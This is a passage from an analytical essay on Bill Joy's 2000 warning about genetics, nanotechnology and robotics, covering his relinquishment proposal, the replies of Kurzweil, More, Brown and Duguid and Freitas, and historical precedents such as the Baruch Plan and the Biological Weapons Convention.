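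Some bacteria can double every twenty minutes in a warm broth, but limited food and predators keep them from overrunning the planet. Assemblers could do far worse only if they could live on almost anything and had no effective enemies. Drexler thought this was possible, and in a passage that Joy quotes, he describes tough, omnivorous artificial "bacteria" that blow about like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust in days. Specialists called this the gray goo problem.

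Joy warned that a simple laboratory accident could create gray goo. He also cited the discovery that a peptide, a chain of thirty-two amino acids, can speed up its own synthesis, and took it as a sign that self-replication might be harder to control than people had thought. But the peptide could do far less than gray goo would, since chemists had to supply it with two ready-made pieces, which it only helped to join.

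Joy had known about the problem for years. In 1989 he told a nanotechnology conference that scientists could not simply do their science and ignore the ethics. He also used to ask people to design a vampire with nanotechnology, with extra credit for an antidote. Physicists then convinced him that nanotechnology might not work, or at least not soon.

Joy changed his mind about nanotechnology in the summer of 1999, when the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that electronic circuits made from single molecules were now practical. This was a weak reason to expect assemblers, because a molecule that works as a switch cannot build anything, let alone a copy of itself. Joy linked the two mostly on financial grounds, since he expected molecular circuits to be profitable enough to attract heavy investment in the rest of nanotechnology.

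### Flight and shields

Joy considered two proposals for living with these dangers without giving anything up. The first was to leave Earth and colonise the galaxy. He asked who would take responsibility for those left behind, which would be most of us, and he thought our problems would probably follow us. The plan he describes also depends on probes that copy themselves as they travel from star to star, so the colonists would rely on the kind of machine they were fleeing.

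Others hoped for shields, such as the artificial immune system Drexler had suggested for the biosphere, made of tiny machines that would attack dangerous replicators. Joy replied that nothing could prevent it from attacking the biosphere itself, as immune systems sometimes attack the body they protect. He expected similar trouble with shields against engineered germs and robots, and did not think anyone could build them in time. He quoted the writer Arthur C. Clarke, who thought that local missile defences might at best let through only a few per cent of the missiles. A shield that let through the same share of a self-replicating weapon might fail, because what got through could multiply.

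Joy dismissed shields too quickly. Vaccines and antivirus programs are imperfect shields with side effects, and people are much better off for having them. He also holds shields to a standard that his own remedy could not meet. If a single escaped replicator can destroy the biosphere, a ban that one laboratory breaks has failed as badly as a shield with one hole. He could fairly answer that a failed ban creates no new danger, but that is a weak reason to do without defences.

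Having ruled out flight and shields, Joy calls relinquishment "the only realistic alternative". An argument by elimination works only if it covers every option, but he gives the ordinary ways of controlling a dangerous industry a single footnote. It cites David Forrest, a writer on nanotechnology, who argued that no company could pay for destroying the biosphere, so strict liability law would in theory stop the whole field. That leaves only government regulation for protection, which Joy calls "not a comforting thought", though his own proposal would need a great deal of it.

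### What he asked for

Joy took hope from the fact that the United States had given up biological weapons unilaterally, and that international treaties against biological and chemical weapons had followed. He wanted to build on these examples to form "a habit of relinquishing dangerous technologies", with nuclear weapons next. He thought that getting rid of all but a hundred of them would remove the threat of extinction they posed.

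Joy wanted verification for genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (GNR) similar to that for biological weapons, but on an unprecedented scale, covering activity in cyberspace as well as physical sites. The chemical weapons treaty would have been a better model, because it has inspectors and the biological weapons treaty does not.

Joy reasoned that a ban is harder to verify the more the forbidden work resembles legitimate work. Nuclear technology was easier to monitor because its military and commercial uses had been reasonably separate and instruments could detect radioactivity. A laboratory that studies a virus to make a vaccine, however, may look very much like one that plans to spread it. Inspectors would therefore need to see what companies were doing, including their trade secrets. Joy thought new forms of intellectual property protection might make this acceptable, but he did not describe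 them, and he expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy and freedom.

Joy called verification difficult but not unsolvable, yet the more seriously one takes his warning about small groups, the less plausible that becomes. He considered GNR so dangerous because a few people could misuse it without a large plant or rare materials. Inspectors look for plants and materials, so if Joy is right, they would have no mines or reactors to monitor and would have to check a great many ordinary rooms instead.

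Joy also wanted scientists and engineers to adopt a strong code of conduct, like the Hippocratic oath, and to report violations even at great personal sacrifice. He was answering a call from Hans Bethe, a senior surviving member of the Manhattan Project, for all scientists to stop working on weapons of mass destruction. Whistle-blowing is probably the most practical part of the proposal, because people inside a laboratory know things an inspector would miss. An oath by itself does less. Joseph Rotblat, another Manhattan Project physicist, left Los Alamos in late 1944 after learning that Germany had given up trying to build a bomb, and the work continued without him.

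Joy applied the principle to himself. He was working to make software more reliable, which he believed made the world safer. He wrote that if he came to believe the opposite, he would be morally obliged to stop, and that he could now imagine such a day might come. Wiener had gone further in 1947, when he withheld a paper.

### What he left open

Joy wrote of "certain GNR technologies" and of knowledge that is too dangerous, but he never said which research should stop or how to decide. He does not seem to have wanted broad relinquishment, the surrender of whole fields. He thought golden rice, which scientists had engineered to contain vitamin A, was probably a good thing if they developed it with care, and he described his main concern about genetic engineering as a narrow one, that somebody might create a plague. Dixon read the essay as a proposal to relinquish research and development,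 and found few other practical measures in it.

It is especially hard to define which knowledge to restrict. Joy himself says that ideas can't be withdrawn once they are out, because anyone can copy them freely. A ban on a dangerous idea must therefore come before its discovery, when nobody can be sure what it will be. A particular weapon or machine would be easier to ban, since people can often describe it before it exists.

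He is just as vague about who would decide. "If we could agree, as a species", he writes, people might understand what they should relinquish, but he names no body to make the agreement and says nothing about a country that refused to join. He thinks an arms race over GNR might be the greatest risk of all and would be very hard to end once it had begun. He adds that people are now driven by their own habits and desires, the economic system and a competitive need to know, rather than by war against an implacable enemy, as they were during the Manhattan Project.

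Joy seems to have hoped that people would give up dangerous technologies largely because their values had changed. Drawing on the Dalai Lama and the French writer Jacques Attali, he wanted people to care more for one another and less for endless growth or near immortality. People who wanted less would compete less, but values usually change slowly, and Joy warns in the essay that the last chance to assert control is "rapidly approaching".

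### The forecasts in late 2026

Joy's forecast about computers has held up well. He predicted a millionfold increase in power over thirty years, which is about twenty doublings, or one every eighteen months. A fast home computer in 2000 ran at about a billion cycles a second. Manufacturers now sell large numbers of AI chips that each do more than a thousand trillion simple, low-precision calculations a second, about a million times as many. Ordinary desktop processors have improved far less, perhaps a thousandfold.

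Joy was right that computing progress would continue past 2010, but wrong about the reason. He had once expected it to run into physical limits around then, and he changed his mind because he thought molecular electronics would replace silicon. Instead, engineers kept shrinking silicon transistors and designed chips that do many calculations at once.

Joy wrote that greater computing power seemed to make an intelligent robot possible by 2030. That date looked bold at the time but now looks reasonable. AI programs have proved theorems that had defeated mathematicians for decades, and they often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. Robots' bodies are much less advanced than these programs. Joy also thought it would be "only a small step" from one intelligent robot to a robot species that copied itself. This looks much less likely, because robots would also need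 mines, power stations and chip factories to reproduce without people.

Joy's nanotechnology forecasts failed. He thought the breakthrough to assemblers was quite likely within twenty years, and that molecular electronics would become enormously lucrative within ten. Nobody has built a general-purpose assembler, and molecular electronics has not become a large industry. Assemblers may still be possible, but gray goo, the most vivid danger in the essay, is now the one with the least evidence behind it.

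Joy took his figure for the risk of human extinction, at least 30 per cent, from the philosopher John Leslie. Leslie's estimate, in *The End of the World* (1996), covered the next five centuries, but Joy leaves out that period, so readers could easily take the figure as a forecast for their own lifetimes. Humanity's survival so far is little evidence against the estimate, because a 30 per cent risk spread evenly over five hundred years implies a chance of extinction between 2000 and 2026 of just under 2 per cent.

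In a note, Joy added that Leslie put the danger substantially higher for anyone who accepts the physicist Brandon Carter's "doomsday argument". Carter thought we should be reluctant to believe we are among the very earliest humans who will ever live, as we would be if humanity colonised the galaxy. The argument is a reason to raise an existing estimate of the risk, but it does not produce one by itself. Joy also quoted Kurzweil, who gave humanity "a better than even chance of making it through" and said people had always accused him of being an optimist.

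### How people took the essay

The press noticed the essay at once. The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* (2000) called it a landmark and recommended it, but complained that sensationalists, or perhaps Sun's business rivals, had seized on the quotation from Kaczynski. That is unlikely to have surprised Joy, who had been using the same quotation to startle his friends. Salon's *Killjoy* (2000) recalled that he had last drawn wide attention in 1998, when he was enthusiastically promoting Jini, Sun's new networking technology.

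Some of the reaction was scornful. Postrel's *Joy, to the World* treated the essay as a product of *Wired*'s "hype machine", under a line calling it "a techno-celebrity's childish manifesto". Wired News summed up Silicon Valley's response in a headline as "Zzzzzzz". But people were talking about the essay. At Stanford, Joy debated Kurzweil, Moravec and others before an audience of about five hundred, and Karin (2000), who directed a national supercomputing partnership, reported that July that the article was getting "a lot of buzz". At Harvard, one audience member praised Joy as a heretic against capitalism's belief in unrestrained growth.

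According to Dixon, by October Joy was publishing articles or giving talks on the subject at least once a week. Dixon also mentions a comparison between the essay and Albert Einstein's 1939 letter to President Roosevelt. The comparison is awkward for Joy because Einstein's letter warned of an atomic bomb and helped persuade the government to start work on one.

Joy had written that his immediate hope was for a much larger discussion, and he got one. But no government adopted relinquishment as a policy for GNR, and the companies continued their work.

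### Joy after the essay

Joy appeared with Kurzweil again in December 2001 on the Hoover Institution's *FUTURE SHOCK*, a programme about whether people should embrace such a future or try to stop it. He left Sun in September 2003.

In October 2005 Joy and Kurzweil published an article in *The New York Times*, "Recipe for Destruction". American scientists had reconstructed the influenza virus that killed tens of millions of people in 1918, and the government had put its full genome in a public database. They called publishing the genome extremely foolish. They wanted international agreements among scientific organisations to limit such publications, and a new Manhattan Project to develop defences against viruses.

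This was a more practical proposal than anything in the essay. It argued that people should have kept a particular piece of knowledge out of a public database. It also called for a shield of the general kind that Joy had dismissed five years earlier. He still supported relinquishment, but he now wanted a narrow version of it, along with defences.

He sounded less absolute in other ways too. Danaylov (2010), in *Bill Joy At TED*, took the message of a later talk to be that people cannot pick the future but can steer it. Joy had meanwhile become a green technology investor at the venture capital firm Kleiner Perkins, where he stayed until 2014, according to DW's *Is the savior battery nigh?* He and his colleagues listed "grand challenges", including better batteries, and looked for scientists and engineers who could meet them. In The Purist's *Bill Joy Wants To Save The World*, he says he favoured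 such breakthroughs because they can lead to "a cascade of positive effects". In 2000 he had warned that changes to complex systems cascade in ways that are hard to predict. The two views are compatible, since batteries cannot replicate themselves as the technologies he feared might, but his emphasis had changed.

Scientific American published an October 2011 conversation between Joy and Hillis as *The Coming Entanglement* (2012). The two men agreed that people no longer understood the systems they depended on, such as the Internet. Joy said people were responsible for these systems but could not predict what any action would do to them. He wondered whether that left only the Hippocratic oath, but said it would not work either, "because you can't do nothing".

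This exposes a weakness in the scientists' oath he had proposed in 2000, though it was not a formal retraction, since he was not discussing GNR research at that point. A doctor who is unsure can often leave the patient alone, but, as in the dependence argument, the people who run a network everyone relies on have to keep acting, and doing nothing may itself cause harm.

Joy later became principal and chief scientist at Water Street Capital, according to the Berggruen Institute's *Bill Joy*. More recently he gave a talk on computing from 1975 to 2025 "and beyond" for CSGE, a group of graduate entrepreneurs from Berkeley. In its announcement, CSGE still credits him with "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" and describes him as an investor in and unpaid adviser to a company called Nodra.AI. In his summary of the talk, he promised some thoughts on managing technology and on the future of AI computing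 but did not mention relinquishment.

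## The replies to Joy: can dangerous research be given up?

In April 2000 Joy told Salon that his fondest wish was for someone to tell him he was totally wrong. He said nobody had, and that there was little dispute about his analysis of the problem. Three days later two writers connected with Xerox disputed it in print, and replies kept coming for the next five years. Most critics objected more to his remedy than to his warning.

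Kurzweil, whose remarks in the hotel bar had started Joy worrying, accepted most of the warning. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) wrote that at public debates he often ended up defending Joy against people who thought self-replicating machines were impossible. He said that if he and Joy disagreed, it was over the "granularity" of relinquishment, meaning whether to give up a whole field, such as nanotechnology (broad relinquishment), or only specific dangerous designs or experiments within it (fine-grained relinquishment).

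Kurzweil assumed that Joy wanted the broad kind. This was probably unfair, though Joy's vagueness had invited it.

### The cost of stopping

Kurzweil thought it would obviously be wrong to cancel every bioengineered treatment for millions of people with cancer because somebody might one day misuse the same techniques. He also argued that in a competitive world, giving up technological progress would be "economic suicide" for a company or a nation.

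The transhumanist philosopher Max More made the point about patients much more forcefully. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome human biological limits. His reply, *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (Extropy Institute, 2000), called ageing and death a "serial extinction" already under way, one person at a time. He predicted that later generations would be horrified that crowds had protested against modified crops but had never demonstrated for research on ageing.

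More compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because belief requires little sacrifice and may win an eternity in heaven. He wrote that Joy had likewise weighed a small sacrifice against an immense loss, and had rigged the comparison to do so. More thought relinquishment would require a huge sacrifice and that its chance of success was practically zero.

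He was right to consider the harm a halt would do, but neither man tried to estimate it. Suppose that a ten-year halt delayed treatments that would have prevented one death in ten. Over fifty million people were dying each year, so the halt would cause about fifty million deaths over the decade. In a population of six billion, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save sixty million lives on average, without counting anyone born later. On these invented figures, a halt that cut the risk by that much would save about as many lives as it lost. Counting future generations would favour the halt, but More's estimate of its chance of success would favour continuing the research.

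More added that even if relinquishment improved the odds of survival, it might not be the right choice, because he valued the free search for knowledge above mere survival. Although a person may reasonably take that risk with his own life, More would have been taking it for six billion people, most of whom had never heard of the debate.

Joy told Salon that there were "tens of thousands of good things" to be done with these technologies, but that nobody was dealing with the risks. He also answered the claim that competition leaves no choice. Businesses would be more efficient if they let people starve in the streets, he said, but most Western societies have decided not to allow it. His example shows that a country can limit its own markets, but not that rival countries will accept the same limits, which was the harder part of Kurzweil's objection.

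### Who carries on after a ban

Kurzweil argued that giving up broad areas of technology would drive the work underground, where neither ethics nor regulation would restrain it. Terrorists and other irresponsible people would then have a monopoly on deadly expertise. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he added that only a worldwide totalitarian system could stop progress in these fields. Together, these claims imply that any ban short of totalitarian control would leave the work to irresponsible people.

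More made a similar argument about countries. He wrote that six billion people would never agree to give up technologies with such medical and military value, and that they had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are easier to detect. If responsible countries alone stopped, they would be disarming themselves. He concluded that open societies should develop the dangerous technologies faster, to have defences ready.

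The nuclear example supports More's argument less than he thought. Dozens of countries could have built nuclear weapons, but only nine have them. A restriction that some evade can still be very useful, and so can one that drives research underground, where researchers have to work without journals, open recruitment or ordinary suppliers. But as Joy had argued, genetics and nanotechnology would not need the rare materials that let inspectors track nuclear weapons.

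Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, add a historical case from the law professor Glenn Reynolds. Britain barred private experiments with explosives and rockets in 1875, and Reynolds says that, as a result, German missiles bombarded London rather than the other way round. The example proves very little, because the rockets of 1944 came from an enormous military programme, and a ban on private experiments, as Reynolds describes it, did not stop the British government from running its own.

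Joy's best reply was about how many people would have the technology. He told Salon that managing many companies with disastrous technology in their laboratories would be difficult but not inconceivable, while giving it to every person in the world was inconceivable. If knowledge spreads freely, terrorists will have it too, even if they have no monopoly on it. He therefore thought that people's actions, the information or the tools had to be restricted. One idea was an unpublished patent, which would let a company study a virus and own the results without telling everyone how it worked. He admitted that enforcing secret patents sounded like Kafka and might make matters worse.

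Joy was less clear about whom he feared. In the Salon interview he said he was not worried about commercial companies, only about "crazy people". In Walker's *An Interview with Bill Joy*, also from 2000, he said he worried less about a megalomaniac than about a normal business venture with an unforeseen, disastrous outcome. The difference matters to Kurzweil's argument because a terrorist can work underground, but a company that wants to sell its product cannot easily do so, and a ban is much more likely to stop it.

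### Giving up designs instead of fields

Kurzweil took his main example of fine-grained relinquishment from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had founded to prepare for nanotechnology. The institute had proposed a guideline that engineers should not develop machines that can copy themselves in a natural environment. Self-replicating machines that can function only in a special bath of chemicals would still be acceptable.

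Another example was a ban on replicators that carry their own instructions. In Ralph Merkle's "broadcast architecture", each tiny machine must receive the code for copying itself from a secure central server, so the copying stops if the server stops sending. Nobody can control a germ this way, because living cells carry their instructions in their DNA, and Kurzweil thought this was one way nanotechnology could be safer than biotechnology. Drexler's simpler safeguard, which More mentioned, was a machine that soon stops working unless somebody feeds it an ingredient that is rare in nature. The engineer Toth-Fejel (2000), in *Why the future needs Bill Joy*, thought that anyone able to build a self-replicating machine could fairly easily make it incapable of mutating.

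These are good ideas, and following them would sacrifice very little compared with abandoning a field. But they mostly guard against accidents, because someone who wants to do harm will leave the safeguards out. More made this point when he said that less cautious or less benevolent developers would refuse even fine-grained limits.

A narrow ban may also be harder to check than a broad one. If all nanotechnology were illegal, the existence of a laboratory would be evidence of a violation, but if the ban covered only replicators with their own code, an inspector would have to understand the designs. Kurzweil seems to have recognized that his alternative needed close monitoring, because he also called for regulators and computer-assisted police surveillance. He noted that intelligence agencies were already using automated word-spotting on telephone calls. His system would be far milder than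 the totalitarian one he warned against, but it would still reduce people's privacy somewhat.

Fine-grained relinquishment did little to address the dangers of intelligent machines. Kurzweil acknowledged that nobody could count on robots cleverer than people to stay friendly, yet all his examples of things to give up were physical replicators. Hibbard (2005), in *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil*, found the same gap in the later book, which described defences against engineered germs and nanotechnology in detail but did not deal adequately with the dangers of AI. A dangerous design is hard to identify in advance when the danger comes from what a machine can work out for itself.

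### Computer viruses as a test case

Kurzweil thought people had already dealt with one kind of artificial self-replicator, the computer virus. When viruses first appeared, some people feared that they would eventually destroy the networks they spread through, but programmers developed defences that worked rather like an immune system. He put the damage from viruses at much less than 0.1 per cent of the benefit people get from computers and networks.

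He expected the objection that computer viruses do not kill anyone, and he argued that this strengthened his case. Because viruses are not deadly, some people release them more readily and others take the threat less seriously. Fewer people would release something lethal, and everyone would work much harder to defend against it.

The trouble is that antivirus defence improves through frequent, minor failures. Antivirus companies usually learn about a new virus because it has infected somebody's computer. They study it and send out a remedy, and the owners of the damaged machines restore their files from copies. Nobody can restore a biosphere from a copy, and an average loss of a tenth of one per cent is no comfort if one of the losses might be total. If a defence stops each dangerous release 99 times out of 100, the chance that at least one of a hundred releases gets through is about 63 per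 cent.

Joy had raised the same objection to shields in his essay. He told Salon that a burglar only has to find one house with a broken alarm, while the owner needs an alarm that works. He told Walker that a defence against engineered viruses would have to be perfect.

That is true only if a single failure would be final, and most would not be. An engineered disease might kill millions and still leave time for quarantine and a vaccine. Kurzweil's analogy therefore holds quite well for harms that people can survive and learn from, but fails for the extreme cases that had alarmed Joy.

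His claim about motives is also uncertain. Freitas and Merkle, who favoured defence over bans, still worried about "script kiddies", young people who release viruses that more skilled programmers have written. They retell the journalist Clive Thompson's visit to an Austrian programmer whose website offered a free program for making malicious software. Thompson gave his virus a name, answered a few questions about which files it should destroy, and received it within moments, along with a notice that spreading it was illegal. Most teenagers who would release a virus like this would presumably hesitate to end life on Earth, but one who didn't hesitate could do it with a true replicator.

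### The brakes that Joy could not see

John Seely Brown, Xerox's chief scientist, and Paul Duguid, a social researcher at Berkeley who was also connected with Xerox, accused Joy of tunnel vision in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000). They said he saw the technology clearly but left out the governments, courts, protesters and customers who slow it down and change its direction.

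*Don't Count Society Out* (Brown and Duguid, 2001) compares Joy's fears with the nuclear forecasts of the 1940s and 1950s. In 1940 the physicist R. M. Langer promised every household its own supply of uranium, and family rockets for long journeys. As late as 1974, according to the paper, experts expected about 4,000 American nuclear power plants by the end of the century, but there were only about a hundred. Cost and technical trouble contributed to the shortfall, but so did protest, regulation and the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl.

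Genetically modified food, a more recent case, had looked unstoppable in the late 1990s. Then consumers boycotted it, and Monsanto suspended its work on sterile seeds. A modified maize called StarLink was found where it should not have been, and the company that had earned less than $1 million from licensing it faced costs of hundreds of millions of dollars.

This is good evidence against the claim that a profitable technology cannot be slowed. It is less reassuring about Joy's particular fears, because shoppers can refuse to buy maize, but a boycott would not stop a plague. The nuclear example is awkward too, since the United States and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands of warheads in the same decades as the protests against power stations. People put pressure on technologies they can see and dislike, and these may not be the ones most likely to kill them.

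Joy also told Walker that technology was evolving about a thousand times faster than culture, and that society's ways of reaching agreement could not keep up. He gave no source for the figure, but the worry is reasonable, because people had years to watch nuclear power develop.

Brown and Duguid argued that self-replication has natural limits. Even a weed needs a suitable niche without predators, and a virus that kills its hosts too efficiently destroys its own means of spreading. They thought artificial replicators would be feeble at first and would depend on special environments that people control. They also criticised forecasters who count "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", as though the later steps would follow automatically. This was a fair criticism of Joy's leap from a self-copying peptide to a species of robots.

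Brown and Duguid were much too confident in dismissing intelligent machines. In 2001 they wrote that computer science was still almost as far as ever from matching the learning or language of a five-year-old, and they cited a robotics conference where experts rated the possibility of robots displacing humans at zero on a scale of zero to five. AI systems now converse fluently. Brown and Duguid had also argued that machines would lack common sense because they had no social life, but programs have since learned a surprising amount of it from human writing.

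They thought society should do something, and they wanted new institutions to match the new technologies. They called warnings like Joy's "self-unfulfilling prophecies", which help to prevent the disasters they foretell. "Delay, caution, hesitation, and deferral are not necessarily bad", they wrote. Joy could have agreed with all of that, but they objected to his reliance on scientists of good conscience refusing to do the work, which they considered weak compared with the danger he described. They also warned that exaggerated fears do harm, as when Thomas Malthus's predictions about overpopulation helped to justify harsh treatment of the poor.

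Karin, the supercomputing director, disagreed with most of Joy's analysis, though he did not explain why in any detail. He asked why Joy had named only three technologies when computing already raised hard questions. Vets were putting identity chips in pets, for example, and Karin asked whether parents should have them put in small children. Joy would have answered that a chip cannot copy itself. Karin nevertheless thought Joy had done something invaluable. He wrote that scientists who left such questions to politicians, pundits and patent lawyers would deserve what they got. He also suggested that fear might be keeping people from making good use of nuclear power, whose slowdown Brown and Duguid had cited as reassuring.

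Michael Dertouzos, a computer scientist at MIT, doubted that anyone could decide which technologies to give up. According to the Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*, he pointed out that people still cannot say whether cars have been good or bad on balance, yet Joy wanted them to judge inventions before they existed. This is a strong argument against ruling on whole technologies, but a weaker one against banning something with one obvious use, such as a germ altered to resist every vaccine. If foresight is as poor as Dertouzos said, people also have little basis for assuming that all will be well.

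### How fast could machines eat the biosphere?

Robert Freitas, a researcher at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, made numerical estimates about gray goo, which he preferred to call "global ecophagy", the eating of the environment. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) starts with the smallest machine he thought could digest any living matter. It would have about 70 million atoms, weigh 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kg and need at least about 100 seconds to copy itself.

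All living things together weigh about 5 × 10¹⁵ kg. About 23 per cent of that is carbon, enough for 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kg of machines. To reach that mass from a single machine, the total must grow by a factor of about 7 × 10³². If each new part goes to work as soon as it is ready, the mass multiplies by 2.72 every 100 seconds. After 76 such steps, or 7,600 seconds, the machines would have consumed the whole biosphere in a little over two hours.

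Machines drifting on the wind from one place would need about a month to cover the Earth. But someone who released them at a million places could cut that to forty minutes, so distance protects against an accident but not an attack.

Heat is a more serious limit. Freitas estimated that building a kilogram of machines would give off about 100 million joules, so converting the entire biosphere would release about 5 × 10²³ joules. The Earth can lose the extra heat only by getting warmer and radiating more into space. If it warmed by 4°C, it would radiate roughly 10¹⁶ watts more, and at that rate losing the heat would take about 5 × 10⁷ seconds, or some twenty months. A faster conversion would reveal the machines by their heat, and one that took about twelve days would raise the average temperature to the boiling point of water.

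The calculation depends heavily on the figure of 100 million joules. Drexler thought a thousandth of this might be possible in theory, and then the machines could work a thousand times faster for the same warming. Freitas replied that nobody had a design anywhere near that efficient, and living things, after billions of years of evolution, manage only about 38 million joules per kilogram of carbon. His assumption was therefore reasonable for early machines.

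Some of Freitas's other cases are less comforting. In one, "gray dust" would float in the air, live on sunlight and carbon dioxide, and copy itself in about 46 minutes. It could black out the sky in two days. Instruments could detect the first one per cent of dimming, but only about three and a half hours before complete darkness. Freitas hoped that sensitive dust monitors would raise the alarm much earlier. He proposed launching defensive machines from a million sites to drag fine nets through the whole atmosphere in about a day. They would arrive after the sky had gone dark, but by then the dust would have stopped multiplying exponentially for lack of light.

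An attacker might want only to kill living things, not to convert them into machines. Freitas estimated that about forty grams of hostile machines inside a person could kill in one second. He imagined a hundred billion tiny monitors in each human body, inspecting every cell once a day to catch such machines while they were still few.

He writes in his abstract that every scenario appeared to allow early detection by "vigilant monitoring". That is fair if the monitoring includes these patrols, but the patrols would need nanotechnology about as advanced as the attacker's. The paper is therefore good evidence that gray goo could not happen overnight without anyone noticing, but much weaker evidence that people could stop it.

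Readers noticed the gap. Finney (2000), in *Freitas on Gray Goo*, thanked Freitas for bringing hard numbers to a debate full of generalities, but had several concerns. A follow-up on the same mailing list, *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, argued that nanotechnology would first be used to build better jet fighters and mass-produce nuclear weapons. It argued that even if Freitas was right in every detail, people would have to survive that arms race before they had to worry about dust.

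Joy responded more harshly. Freitas and Merkle report that in late 2000 he called any such shield "so outlandishly dangerous" that he could not imagine anyone would try to use it. Freitas had partly answered this objection by calling for defensive machines that, wherever possible, could not copy themselves. A faulty shield of that kind could not spread, but a hundred billion machines in every human body could still do plenty of harm.

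### A narrow moratorium

As well as defences, Freitas called for an immediate international moratorium on experiments with artificial life in non-biological hardware, by which he meant machines that forage for themselves and reproduce. He exempted computer simulations, which he thought the defenders would need, and biological experiments, which existing guidelines already covered. He also wanted constant satellite monitoring of the Earth for unexplained hot spots and a long research programme on countermeasures.

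So the man who had done most to show that gray goo would spread more slowly than people feared also wanted to ban the experiments most likely to produce it. Others came to support bans too. By 2004 Drexler and his colleague Chris Phoenix were arguing that nanotechnology's benefits didn't require self-replicating machines, because a fixed factory could make the products. They said that the construction of dangerous replicators "can and should be prohibited".

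Freitas and Merkle wanted each use of nanotechnology restricted in proportion to its danger, as explosives are. Anyone may buy a highway flare, only licensed professionals may use large fireworks, and treaties restrict nuclear weapons to a handful of states. Freitas and Merkle opposed a general ban, which they thought would fail and would mainly hold back work on defences.

Joy's position also changed. In late 2003 he said that these technologies would not stop on their own, so people should do what they could "to give the good guys a head start". Freitas and Merkle took this as an admission that they had been right about defence. It may have been, but holding others back can also give someone a head start. In their 2005 article on the 1918 flu virus, Kurzweil and Joy asked for both limits and defences.

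By then Kurzweil, More, Freitas and Merkle had all accepted that people should give up some designs, and Joy had accepted that they should build some defences. They still disagreed about how much to give up and whether the limits should be voluntary, as More wanted, or legally binding. No one had shown that defenders could keep up with attackers. A ban needs inspectors who can recognise a forbidden design inside a legitimate laboratory, and the defences that Freitas proposed need monitors in the soil, the sea, the air and the human body, so neither side had found a way to avoid close surveillance of people.

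## Relinquishment tried: biological weapons, recombinant DNA, nanotechnology and mirror life

Joy and his critics disagreed about what would happen if people tried to give up a dangerous technology, but people had already tried several times. In 1946 the United States offered to hand its atomic weapons work to an international body. In 1969 it gave up biological weapons without waiting for anyone else. Joy considered this the best reason for hope.

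### The Baruch Plan

*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes the problem after Hiroshima as how to prevent destructive uses of atomic energy and a dangerous arms race while sharing the benefits widely. In March 1946, a group of American advisers, including Oppenheimer, proposed a solution in the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

The advisers thought inspection alone would fail. If every country ran its own uranium plants, inspectors would have to judge what each government meant to do with the uranium. The advisers wanted an international authority to own or control all uranium mines and all plants that could make material for bombs. Governments could still do safer work, such as medical research. Opening a secret mine would then break the rules whatever the country planned to do with the ore, so inspectors would only have to find the mine.

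President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the plan to the United Nations, which he did on 14 June 1946. Baruch added that punishment for violators must be certain and that no country should be able to veto it. According to Time, the Soviet Union objected that it could not reconcile inspection with its national security.

The two governments also disagreed about who should go first. The United States wanted to keep its bombs until the controls were working, while the Soviet Union wanted every country to ban and destroy atomic weapons before anyone settled the details of inspection. Each had a reasonable objection to the other's plan. Under the Soviet plan, the Americans would have had to give up their bombs without knowing whether the Soviet Union was building one. Under the American plan, the Soviets would have had to open their mines and factories to foreigners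 while only the Americans had bombs. The Soviet Union was already building a bomb, and early inspections would probably have exposed the work.

That December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and it could not get past a Soviet veto in the Security Council. According to Signore Galilei's blog post *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), negotiations continued until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. The UN dissolved the commission in 1952.

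Joy cites the historian Richard Rhodes, who thought that Baruch had doomed the plan by insisting on sanctions, but that Stalin's government would almost certainly have rejected it anyway. The Soviets had shown little eagerness even before Baruch was involved. When the foreign ministers met in Moscow in December 1945, the Soviet side put atomic energy last on a long agenda, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*.

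The failure of the Baruch Plan is poor evidence that inspection doesn't work, because its inspections were never tried. Los Alamos National Laboratory credits the plan with a legacy in today's nuclear safeguards. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957 with much weaker powers than the plan proposed, inspects civilian nuclear plants in most of the world. After South Africa dismantled its six bombs around 1990, the agency's inspectors were able to check that it had done so. But South Africa's government had by then decided that it was better off without the bombs, which neither the Soviet Union nor the United States had decided in 1946.

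### A weapon the United States could do without

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would destroy its biological weapons and limit its research on them to defence. He asked for nothing in return. A few months later he extended the decision to toxins, which are poisons that living things make.

Joy explains the decision by saying that these weapons would take enormous effort to create, but once they existed, rogue nations or terrorists could easily duplicate them. This was only one of the reasons. The United States had nuclear weapons to deter its enemies, and many officers doubted that germs would be reliable in battle. Biological weapons would have been more useful to a poor country that could not afford a nuclear bomb, so the United States stood to gain if everyone gave them up and would lose little if it gave them up alone.

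The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972 and came into force in 1975. Its members, now more than 180 countries, promise not to develop, make or stockpile biological weapons, but they may study dangerous germs for medicine and defence. The convention has no inspectors, but a member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

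The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly enlarged its weapons programme. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes that looked civilian but applied the new molecular biology to weapons. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked in the programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth only in 1992. South Africa also belonged to the convention and ran a secret programme in the 1980s.

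The American renunciation did not reassure the Soviets, who most needed reassuring. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the Soviet programme who later emigrated to the United States, wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon's announcement and assumed the Americans had hidden their programme better. Without inspectors, the Americans had no good way to prove them wrong. In 1975 a Senate committee found that the CIA had in fact kept a small store of shellfish toxin in defiance of Nixon's order.

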